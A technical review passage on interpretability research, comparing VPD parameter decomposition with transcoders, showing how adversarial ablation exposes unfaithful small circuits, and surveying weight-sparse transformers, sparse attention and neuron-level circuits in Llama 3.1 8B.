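If the original model were certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.83 would mean that the ablated model gave that token a probability of 0.44. Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. So after 160 steps, the search has found ablations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents that make the model worse than uniform guessing. The researchers don't expect or want complete robustness, but they believe a better search during training could make the decomposition much more robust.

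An analyst can also group subcomponents from different matrices into larger components. The researchers' method merges subcomponents that are often important at the same token position. One component it found, for left angle brackets, has parts in two attention layers. The method can't detect a mechanism whose parts work at different positions, as those of an induction head might. Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* tested two ways of grouping subcomponents on toy networks with known mechanisms. Grouping those that work at the same time did better than using a measure based on output gradients, though Mayner had expected the opposite.

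### Counting unlike units

The researchers compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once and measuring the rise in the model's loss. At equal sparsity, VPD caused a smaller rise than either per-layer or cross-layer transcoders. But "equal sparsity" is hard to define, because the units do different amounts of work. In this model, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, which gives the following sizes:

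| unit | what it does | numbers needed to describe it |
|--|--|--|
| latent of a per-layer transcoder | reads one MLP layer's input and writes its output | 1,536 |
| first-layer latent of a cross-layer transcoder | reads one layer's input and writes to all four outputs | 3,840 |
| VPD subcomponent of an MLP matrix | forms part of one of the layer's two matrices | 3,840 |

VPD needs at least one subcomponent from each of an MLP layer's two matrices, or 7,680 numbers, to get from the layer's input to its output. A per-layer transcoder needs one latent, which has a fifth as many numbers. Counting active units per matrix therefore favours VPD, while counting latents where they are read favours cross-layer transcoders, because their latents can write to several layers.

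VPD did better on all three counts the researchers used: active units per matrix or transcoder, active units per reconstructed MLP output, and total active parameters. None of these counts includes the neurons between the two MLP matrices. VPD keeps those neurons, which a transcoder replaces, so an analyst still has to work out how the active subcomponents combine there. First measurements suggest that most pairs of subcomponents interact little at the neurons, though the researchers call the measure crude.

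### Training on the same objective

VPD trains on the model's final predictions, whereas transcoders usually train to reproduce each layer's activations. This gave VPD an advantage in the first comparison, which tested effects on the final predictions, so the researchers also trained transcoders on those predictions.

This required choosing what each transcoder should receive as input. It could be the residual stream from the original model, or the one altered by the errors of earlier transcoders. The table gives the rise in loss for per-layer transcoders trained each way, and for VPD:

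| | tested on original inputs | tested on altered inputs |
|--|--|--|
| transcoders trained on original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| transcoders trained on altered inputs | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD no longer outperforms the transcoders when they are tested as they were trained. With 16 active latents per layer, for example, transcoders trained and tested on original inputs raised the loss by 0.23, while VPD raised it by 0.42. But transcoders did far worse under the condition they weren't trained on, and cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. A transcoder that reproduced its layer faithfully should do about equally well under both conditions, so these transcoders must have learned to work together, for example by correcting one another's errors.

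This is good evidence against transcoders trained on final predictions, but weaker evidence for VPD. VPD's training ablates parts of randomly chosen sets of matrices, so its training conditions resembled both test conditions. A transcoder trained on a mixture of inputs might also be more stable. Transcoders trained one layer at a time were the most stable, with a rise of 0.13 to 0.19 when they replaced a single layer and 0.56 to 0.99 when they replaced all four.

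The same team developed VPD and trained the transcoders. The transcoders were trained on 500 million tokens, while VPD's 400,000 training steps used about 13 billion. The published results don't show how much the transcoders would have improved with more training.

In the interpretability test, a language model saw several examples on which a unit was active and one on which it was not, and had to pick out the inactive one. VPD subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder latents and better than latents from transcoders trained on final predictions. VPD scored much lower unless importances below 0.1 were ignored. The researchers justify this cutoff by noting that it raises the model's loss only slightly, from 2.94 to 2.95.

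### More capacity without more subcomponents

Transcoders tend to use whatever capacity they have. In the researchers' tests, a transcoder with eight times as many latents had nearly eight times as many live ones. When they varied VPD's capacity from half to four times that of the main run, the number of live subcomponents stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction stayed about the same. (This count includes only subcomponents active at least once in a million tokens, so it is lower than 9,972.)

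The reason is the ablation tests, which ruled out the filler trick in SPD in a similar way. If VPD split one mechanism into many narrow subcomponents and marked only one as important at a time, the tests would switch some of the others back on and spoil the output.

Having more than one match in a larger transcoder was taken as a sign that a latent had split, where a match meant that the two output directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. Of the live latents in a per-layer transcoder with about 4,000 latents per layer, 57% had more than one match in a version with about 32,000. For VPD, only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest version had more than one match in the largest.

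The second result is less impressive than it looks, because VPD's subcomponents vary a lot from run to run. The researchers repeated the training with different random starting values and matched each direction to the most similar one in another run. The average similarities were:

| | similarity between runs |
|--|--|
| per-layer transcoder, usual training | 0.81 |
| cross-layer transcoder, usual training | 0.61 |
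| per-layer transcoder, trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| VPD, directions that subcomponents read | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions that subcomponents write | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |

If a typical subcomponent's similarity to its closest counterpart in another run is near or below the threshold of 0.5, few subcomponents will have two matches, whether or not splitting occurs. The flat live count is therefore better evidence about splitting.

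The variation also makes it harder to treat the subcomponents as the only correct set of mechanisms for the network. The researchers suggest that many decompositions may be equally faithful. If so, an analyst could put more trust in a finding that recurs across runs than in one that depends on a particular subcomponent.

### Attention spread over several heads

VPD decomposes attention matrices the same way as MLP matrices. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* presents this as one of the method's main advantages, because earlier methods worked poorly on computations that span several heads. A VPD subcomponent belongs to a whole matrix, so it can extend across all the heads in a layer.

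With the query and key matrices both split into subcomponents, a head's score for an earlier token becomes a sum over pairs:

score = sum of (query activation × pair weight × key activation)

The pair weight is fixed for a given head and distance between the two tokens. In the model's second attention layer, VPD found 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, so there are at most 720 pairs to examine.

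One pair of query and key subcomponents accounts for much of the layer's attention to recent tokens. The query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%, and their pair weight is large only at short distances. One head in the layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several others also attend to recent tokens. Ablating the query subcomponent sharply reduced this attention in all of these heads. Ablating other query subcomponents made no noticeable difference.

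The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention to the boundaries between pieces of text. Some heads attend to nearby boundaries, and one attends to boundaries much further back. A third behaviour occurs mostly in one head, where a query subcomponent for verbs such as "is" and "seems" directs attention to an earlier "it" or "there", sometimes to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

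The researchers consider the spread of the weights only suggestive of a shared computation. The ablation is stronger evidence. The pair for recent tokens may still combine several mechanisms, because it is in use on almost every token and ablation can't separate circuits that are always in use.

### The princess and her crown

The researchers also traced how the model completes particular sentences. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". To do this, it has to predict a pronoun and use the information that the subject is female.

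To find the relevant subcomponents, they froze the decomposition and learned new importances for this one prediction. A penalty removed as many subcomponents as possible while the model kept predicting "her". They did this first with simple masking, which keeps the chosen subcomponents and removes all the rest. The resulting graph has only six subcomponents, in two paths:

- The first path starts at "princess" and runs through two subcomponents in the first MLP layer, which appear to pass on that the word is female. Two subcomponents in the last attention layer then carry this information to "lost", where it raises the score for "her".
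- The second path starts at "lost" and runs through two subcomponents in the third MLP layer. One recognises verbs, and the other is important when a pronoun is likely to follow.

The account is plausible, and an experiment on the original model supports part of it. Ablating the last subcomponent in the first path changed the model's top prediction from "her" to "his". One subcomponent in that path responds both to female names and to unrelated text, perhaps scientific writing, so VPD's penalty on combined mechanisms doesn't always work.

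The six subcomponents alone give "her" a probability of 0.895, which is higher than the original model's. They also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". This would be a success by the usual standard for a circuit, which is that it should reproduce the behaviour without the rest of the model.

The researchers then let an adversary choose how much of each omitted subcomponent to switch back on. After only four steps of search, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. They repeated the pruning with random ablations, and again with both random and adversarial ones:

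| ablations used for pruning | subcomponents | "her", simple masking | "her", random ablation | "her", adversarial ablation |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| none beyond simple masking | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| random | 14 | not reported | not reported | below 0.0005 |
| random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

In the graph of 150 subcomponents, the same two paths contribute most to the prediction. The researchers did not try to explain all the other subcomponents, but some probably suppress competing predictions. The six-part graph doesn't need those because it also lacks the subcomponents that promote the competitors, which would explain why it is more confident than the full model. Even the larger graph is incomplete, since its probability under adversarial ablation is below the original 0.586.

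On a matching prompt about a prince, the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. Adversarial pruning left 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the princess graph. The prince graph has no path for femaleness. Simple masking again left six subcomponents, and those six predicted "his" when run on the princess prompt. The model may therefore default to "his" unless the text points to a woman.

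### What a small circuit leaves out

Many methods for finding circuits use something like simple masking. They keep a small set of neurons, heads or latents, remove the others or replace them with fixed values, and check whether the behaviour remains. The princess case shows that a circuit can pass this test even when the behaviour also depends on many parts outside it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that the same problem probably affects a large share of published circuits.

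The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 may have been an earlier sign of this, since the small set of transcoder latents worked partly because it excluded the harmful 24th latent.

The best evidence that adversarial ablation gives a truer picture comes from another prompt, "<u,v>". The model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547 after "v". Adversarial pruning left 158 subcomponents, including five that write the output of the second attention layer at that position. The researchers removed these five in three settings:

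| | closing bracket after the removal |
|--|--|
| original model | 0.015 |
| 158-part graph, simple masking | about 1.000 |
| 158-part graph, adversarial ablation | 0.021 |

Simple masking would have led an analyst to conclude that the five subcomponents don't matter, but the model hardly predicts the bracket without them.

Some of the 150 subcomponents may be there only to resist the adversary's attacks, so the model may need fewer to predict "her". The researchers were pruning for a single prompt, so they could not make the adversary use the same ablations on many texts. They limited it to subcomponents that the full decomposition had marked as important on that prompt, but it could still exploit noise among those.

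A higher penalty on importances also makes a graph smaller. For the princess prompt, the penalty was 1.0 for the six-part graph and 0.09 for the larger one, so heavier pruning could explain part of the difference in size. In the bracket example, the penalties were much closer, at 0.1 and 0.05, but the graphs still had 14 and 158 subcomponents, so most of that gap is probably due to the adversary.

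An analyst can still use a small graph to find the main path, but it is a poor basis for predicting the effects of changing other parts of the model. This matters if an overseer wants to remove a dangerous behaviour and has found only the few parts that are enough to produce it. Even the larger graphs show only how strongly subcomponents influence one another on a particular prompt. They do not specify how the neurons and attention heads combine their inputs, so nobody could use them to calculate the model's output.

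### Rewriting an emoticon

If a subcomponent has one clear role, an analyst should be able to change that role by hand. The researchers tried this on a subcomponent in the third MLP layer that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but has little or no activity on colons elsewhere.

They kept the subcomponent's read direction and replaced its write direction with one that raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o".

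They compared the edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. The LoRA versions learned to predict "o" at the same places while changing other predictions as little as possible. The researchers then measured unwanted changes in two ways, on the 20 tokens either side of each emoticon and across text in general:

| LoRA training examples | unwanted changes near emoticons | unwanted changes in general text |
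|--|--|--|
| 10 | LoRA better | manual edit better |
| 947 | LoRA better | LoRA better |

The manual edit therefore performs worse than a well-trained LoRA, although it needs no training beyond the decomposition. The researchers chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to them, and they describe the example as cherry-picked. However, the manual edit was the first editing technique they tried, and LoRA benefited from VPD, since they used the subcomponent's activity to choose its training examples.

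Goodfire takes the edit as a demonstration that VPD identifies real mechanisms in the model. The edit does show that the read direction picks out emoticons, because otherwise it would have affected ordinary colons too. But another method might find an equally useful direction, and Goodfire did not try the same edit with a neuron or a transcoder latent.

*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, fine-tuned the same model through chosen subcomponents and got better results when it limited training to a single subcomponent that seemed to be only about German. Like the emoticon edit, this suggests that the labels can help people decide what to change, but it is one exploratory example.

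### Larger models

Decomposing this small model took a lot of compute. VPD predicts causal importance with a separate eight-layer transformer that receives activations from all 24 matrices. Its listed dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the original model. The decomposition used about 13 billion tokens, compared with 52 billion for training the original model. Multiplying weights by tokens suggests that the transformer took about twice as much compute as training that model, and the adversarial search added more.

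The researchers expect larger models to require further work on the method as well as more computing power. Two learning rates and the strength of the importance penalty usually need careful tuning for each new model, and deeper models may need more adversarial steps.

An outside test of VPD on larger models gave poor results. In September 2026, *Weights Read and Write Features* compared it with a rival method that ties each weight component to a feature in the model's activations. The researchers, at the University of Florida, decomposed one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, with an average of 32 active components per token. On Gemma, they found:

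| | VPD | rival method |
|--|--|--|
| success at spotting the intruder (chance is 0.20) | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| overlap between the tokens on which two components are active | 0.44 | 0.03 |

VPD's components were recognisable only at chance level, and many were active on the same tokens. The rival method also did clearly better on Qwen.

The Florida researchers attribute this to VPD's reliance on the model's final output. In a deep model, the training signal must pass back through many layers before it reaches the matrix under study. Their method instead trains on the matrix's own output. Adding this objective to VPD improved its results, but it still did worse than their method.

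The developers of a competing method reported these results, and VPD's own developers reported the favourable ones. A score at chance could mean that VPD fails at this scale or that it needed different settings. The competing method leaves out VPD's requirement that unimportant components be removable in any combination, because adding it had mixed or negative effects. More recognisable components are therefore not necessarily more faithful, and the comparison did not test either method under adversarial ablation.

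## Models trained to be sparse from the start

Every method described so far looks for a sparser description of a finished model, so the analyst has to ask whether the description matches the model. An alternative is to train a model that is itself sparse. The analyst can then study the model directly, but it is a different model from the ones people use. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes that a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections, might be much easier to understand.

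### Keeping most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They applied the same rule to embeddings and biases. They kept all the weights at first, then steadily reduced the share over the first half of training. The optimiser still calculates an update for every weight, so a zeroed weight can return if its update is large enough. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. One exception to the sparsity is a dense table of how likely each token is to follow each other token, which means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

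The residual stream of an ordinary transformer has no natural axes. In a weight-sparse model, rotating the residual stream would make most of the zero weights non-zero, so training gives the individual coordinates, which Gao and colleagues call channels, a special status. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many of them.

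Jacobian SAEs also aim for sparse connections. A short post from the OpenAI side, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, argues that sparse weights are a more straightforward way to ensure them, without any interference weights, but at "a terrible cost" in training.

### Measuring interpretability by circuit size

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. In one, it closes a string with either a single or a double quote. In another, it follows a variable with either ".add" or "+=", and the right choice depends on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

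For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it, called a circuit. A node in a circuit is a neuron, a single coordinate of an attention head's query, key or value vector, or a point where a layer reads or writes a residual channel. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel therefore makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

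The search learns a single on/off switch for each node that applies to all prompts and token positions. It balances performance on the task against the number of nodes kept, and fixes each removed node at its average activation over the training text. The target loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer. The researchers measure interpretability by the number of edges in the circuit, averaged over the tasks.

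Circuits from a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model that predicted code equally well. Part of this difference arises because circuit size is measured in edges. If five nodes feed five others, a dense model has 25 edges between them, while a sparse model may have only five. Fewer edges leave less to explain, but the analyst has to understand ten nodes in both cases. Removing a circuit while keeping the rest of the model severely harmed performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

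### How the model closes a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It starts at the opening quote, which the model sees as a single token together with the bracket before it:

1. The token's embedding writes to the residual stream, with one channel for single quotes and another for double quotes.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels. Neuron 985 detects a quote of either kind, and neuron 460 records which kind it is.
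3. At the end of the string, head 82 in attention layer 10 looks for the opening quote. It uses the signal from neuron 985 as its key and the signal from neuron 460 as its value. The query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the quote and skips the text in between.
4. The head copies the value to the current position, where its sign determines the prediction.

| opening quote | neuron 985 (key) | neuron 460 (value) | prediction |
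|--|--|--|--|
| double | positive | positive | double |
| single | positive | negative | single |

The researchers tested whether the query is constant by fixing it at one value across all the training text. This raised the model's loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. Treating the query as constant is therefore mostly right, but its variation seems to have some use elsewhere.

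The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the 9 in this circuit. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could work out such a small circuit without knowing the task in advance. But some of its nodes have different meanings in different parts of the training text.

### Predicting a mistake

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. A later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

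An average is a poor way to count. Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else:

| | opening brackets | tokens | average |
|--|--|--|--|
| short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 |

If the threshold were 0.15, the model would wrongly treat the long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of error from the circuit and found it in the full model. They also made the model treat a flat list as nested by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. Making the list longer also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

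This is better evidence than the size of the circuit, because the explanation predicted what the unpruned model would do on new kinds of input. However, the researchers had picked three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. The main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the explanation have another 1,217. The researchers could only partly explain the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string.

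### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models mostly had smaller circuits again, though the advantage was weaker on one of the three tasks. But several of the circuits did not match what the full model was doing.

In one test, Drori used a meaningless task: predicting "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The real task, predicting "she" or "he", took about 10 nodes. In another case, the full model attended strongly to the name in the sentence, while the pruned circuit attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the value nodes it kept responded almost only to names.

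A third test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right about 81% of the time. Many of the 77 circuits that met the target loss gave the right pronoun almost no probability on these sentences, so they must have relied on the second name.

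Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. The problem may also be milder in OpenAI's circuits, because Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead of their average, which made the circuits smaller but may have made them less faithful. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test is imperfect. In early work, they found it much harder to get circuits that still worked when the supposedly irrelevant nodes were given values from other text. The tiny circuits that failed under adversarial ablation in Goodfire's model had a similar weakness. Even when a model's weights really are sparse, pruning it can give an analyst a false account of how it performs a task.

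### Describing single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning by studying when each weight matters across all the training text. They set one MLP weight to zero, found the tokens whose predictions changed most, and showed them to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions meant to identify where the weight matters. One function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

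To score a function, they restored the weight only where the function says it matters, and then only where it says it doesn't. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the model's loss by 100 units:

| where the weight works | rise in loss | share of the damage repaired |
|--|--|--|
| nowhere | 100 | 0 |
| only where the function applies | 10 | 0.90 |
| only where it does not apply | 95 | 0.05 |

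The score is the lower of 0.90 and 1 − 0.05, so it is 0.90. A weight passes if its best function scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. A function that selects half of all positions at random would score about 0.5.

The researchers then tested each function on text that the language model had not seen. In a stricter test, they used ten new samples and required a reliably high average:

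| | passed on one new sample | passed the stricter test |
|--|--|--|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages cover only non-zero weights. The paper's headline figure for sparse models, 12 to 31%, falls between the results of the two tests. Using a different language model changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the ranking of the four models.

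Part of the gap may arise because dense models spread computation across many weights. Most of these weights have tiny effects, which are hard to describe because they are close to the measurement noise. About a quarter of the large-effect weights in the sparse models passed the stricter test, but the dense models had few large-effect weights for comparison.

The descriptions can reveal more than a neuron's label does. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights include separate ones for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. A weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the functions could check only the current token, because a quote mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When the functions could also check the previous eight tokens, the best one scored 0.83. More complex functions might therefore explain more of the weights.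 But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that even a perfect score would show only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

### Capability, size and cost

In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Doubling the number of neurons halves the average number of connections per neuron and increases the number of possible positions for the non-zero weights. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

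Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed this as an unsolved problem.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units that do this can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. These faster units are inefficient when the weights are scattered through a mostly empty matrix. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that even specialised hardware could not close it, because moving individual weights around a chip takes extra space. They therefore consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way.

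### Sparsely gated linear neurons

A model can use few of its weights at a time without having mostly zero weights. Schug replaces each MLP layer with a large pool of linear neurons and a gating network that selects a few for each token:

output = g₁ · w₁(v₁ · x) + g₂ · w₂(v₂ · x) + …

Neuron i reads the direction vᵢ and writes the direction wᵢ, and its gate gᵢ sets how strongly it contributes. Each layer runs several pools of these neurons in parallel and selects eight neurons from each pool. When the gate values are fixed, the layer is a low-rank linear map. Mixtures of linear transforms have a similar form, but researchers fit them to existing models, whereas Schug trains the whole language model with these layers in place.

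With the same training compute, the new layers predicted better than ordinary MLP layers at all four budgets tested, and they were competitive with existing mixture-of-experts designs. However, this comparison measures compute in arithmetic operations, not running time, and current hardware handles dense layers more efficiently. The largest models had up to 4 billion parameters, and less than 0.1% of their MLP parameters were active on each token. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, adding a nonlinear function to the neurons raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1.

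Schug studied interpretability in a much smaller, four-layer model trained on children's stories. Tokens with similar roles tended to select similar sets of neurons. For example, the set for one dog's name resembled the sets for other names.

Schug also tested whether the choice of neurons affects factual recall, using a model that had learned simple associations such as "The turtle was slow". Schug ran one such prompt with the gates from a prompt about a different noun, while the neurons still processed the original data. The prediction moved only moderately towards the adjective that fits the other noun. Changing the gates at the noun had more effect than changing them at "was", which suggests that the model retrieves the association as soon as it reads the noun. Changing the gates in all four layers had a much larger effect than changing them in any one layer.

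The gates therefore have some causal role in recall. But each neuron can still read from and write to every residual channel, and the analyst still has to work out why the gating network selected it. Attention also remained dense, and Schug did not test whether individual neurons have clear meanings.

### Sparse attention

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, make the links between tokens sparse instead. They modify an existing model directly, so the analyst again has no substitute model to check. Each attention head has a binary gate for every pair of tokens, and the probability that the gate is open depends on how well the query and key match. Further training reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss close to a target. If the loss rises above the target, the penalty on open gates weakens.

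| | original loss | loss after sparse training | attention links still in use |
|--|--|--|--|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | about 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | about 2.29 | 0.44% |

GPT-2 processed 64 tokens at a time in this experiment, so an average head used fewer than ten links for the whole text. The sparse OLMo model also largely kept its performance on standard benchmarks.

Circuits became smaller too. On a task that involved repeating a sequence of letters, nine heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

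Sparse attention can also help explain why a head attends where it does, which attribution graphs usually don't show. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and traced how each answered "small" when prompted for the opposite of "large". Five heads carried most of the influence from "large" to the answer in the sparse model, compared with more than 40 in the original. With so few heads, the researchers could trace what determined their attention. Latents for "opposite" and "large" shaped the keys, and latents related to the bracketed word shaped the queries. Because the MLP layers were still dense, the analysis relied on transcoders and was subject to their errors.

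The extra training can reorganise a model's connections. The nine heads explain how the new model copies letters, but the original may do it differently, even though the two models predict text almost equally well.

### From small sparse models to dense ones

One remaining objection is that studying a small, readable model may reveal little about the large dense models people use. In a comment on Leo Gao's post announcing the OpenAI work, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to circuits for a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

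Gao and colleagues hope to build a series of interpretable models up to GPT-3's ability and look for patterns that also occur in dense models. They found that sparse and dense models have trouble with largely the same tokens, which is early evidence of similarity. The correlation was about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random starting values. The failure on long lists also suggests similarity. But models can make similar mistakes for different reasons, and nobody has compared the circuits at that scale. If the ratio of compute stayed the same, a sparse model as capable as GPT-3 would also need at least 100 times as much compute as a dense one.

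Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at once. A language model's descriptions of these neurons predicted their activity with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss. They then trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to reproduce the output of one sparse layer. A typical dense neuron mixed signals from about 150 sparse neurons, and each sparse neuron's signal was concentrated in about 20 dense ones. Superposition would predict this pattern, but the result may not carry over to ordinary dense models, which aren't trained to imitate a sparse layer.

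The same model also provided a test for transcoders and SAEs, because its true neurons were known. Korznikov and colleagues gave both methods the right number of latents and level of sparsity. The average cosine similarity between each true neuron and the output direction of its closest latent was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. The transcoder therefore recovered the neurons imperfectly, even though its reconstruction error was only 1%.

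A more direct way to learn about a dense model is to link a sparse model to it. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between it and an existing dense model. Each attention and MLP layer has a bridge before it. Training rewards accurate translations, and it also rewards hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other for matching the dense model's predictions.

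They tested this on a four-layer dense model. In the sparse model, they found a channel that records the type of an opening quote, changed its value from double to single, and used a bridge to translate the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a second test, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's prediction moved in the expected direction, but less strongly.

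These results show that the bridges can find a direction in the dense model that affects the right behaviour, but not that the dense model computes the quote type through the same connections. The hybrids switch between the models only once, so training leaves most combinations of layers untested. Tying the models together also brings back the problem that sparse training was meant to avoid, because the analyst again has to trust a substitute for the model being studied.

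Bridges might still be useful for studying particular behaviours. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on text that involves an important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. This would take less compute than covering everything a frontier model can do, but they had not yet tried it.

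## Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Sparse training produces readable parts, but in a model that nobody deploys, and using a bridge to connect it to a dense model again leaves the analyst studying a substitute for the dense model. An analyst could avoid both problems by tracing circuits through the neurons that an ordinary model already has. Anthropic's researchers rejected this option in 2023, writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Most later work on circuits started from that view and compared other units with neurons only weakly, if at all. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a stronger comparison on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B and found that neurons gave circuits about as small as SAE latents did.

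### Scoring a circuit on verb agreement

The comparison uses a benchmark that Marks and colleagues had used for their sparse feature circuits. It tests whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. Each example pairs two unfinished sentences that differ in whether the relevant noun is singular or plural:

| template | sentence | verb | paired sentence | verb |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| simple | The parents | are | The parent | is |
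| noun in between | The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |
| clause in between | The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| inside a clause | The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |

For each template, the researchers found a circuit with 300 pairs and tested it on 40 others. They measured the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the other form, written m below. To test a circuit, they ran the model with every unit outside the circuit fixed at its average activation, a procedure called mean ablation. Two formulas summarise the results:

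faithfulness = (m(circuit alone) − m(none)) / (m(full model) − m(none))

completeness = (m(all but the circuit) − m(none)) / (m(full model) − m(none))

Here "none" means every unit is set to its average value. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

Suppose the correct verb leads by 5 in the full model and by 1 when every unit is replaced by its average. If the circuit alone gives a lead of 4.6, its faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9. If the model without the circuit still gives a lead of 1.4, the completeness is (1.4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.1. A high completeness would mean that other units can do the same job, so the circuit is only part of the explanation. Faithfulness in this sense measures only the output, so it is much weaker than mechanistic faithfulness.

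### Counting neurons before the final projection

Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are because they treated the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as neurons. By that point, the layer's final matrix has mixed all the neurons together, and the coordinates belong to the residual stream, which has no natural axes. Arora and colleagues instead used each neuron's activation just before that matrix, after the nonlinear function has acted on each neuron separately.

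This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller at similar faithfulness and completeness. The reduction was roughly the same in Gemma-2-2B. Attribution scores, which estimate how much each unit matters, varied more between neurons than between output coordinates, so a few top neurons could cover more of the total effect. The top neurons were spread across the model's layers, while the top output coordinates were mostly in the last two.

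SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by improving the attribution scores.

### Estimating a neuron's effect with RelP

Activation patching measures a unit's effect directly. The analyst runs the model on one sentence, gives the unit the activation it has on the paired sentence, and records how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every unit, and Llama 3.1 8B has more than 450,000 neurons at each token position. Gradients can estimate all the effects in one backward pass, but they describe only the effects of tiny changes in activation. Integrated gradients, the usual remedy, average the gradient over several steps between the two activations. Arora and colleagues used ten steps, which takes ten backward passes.

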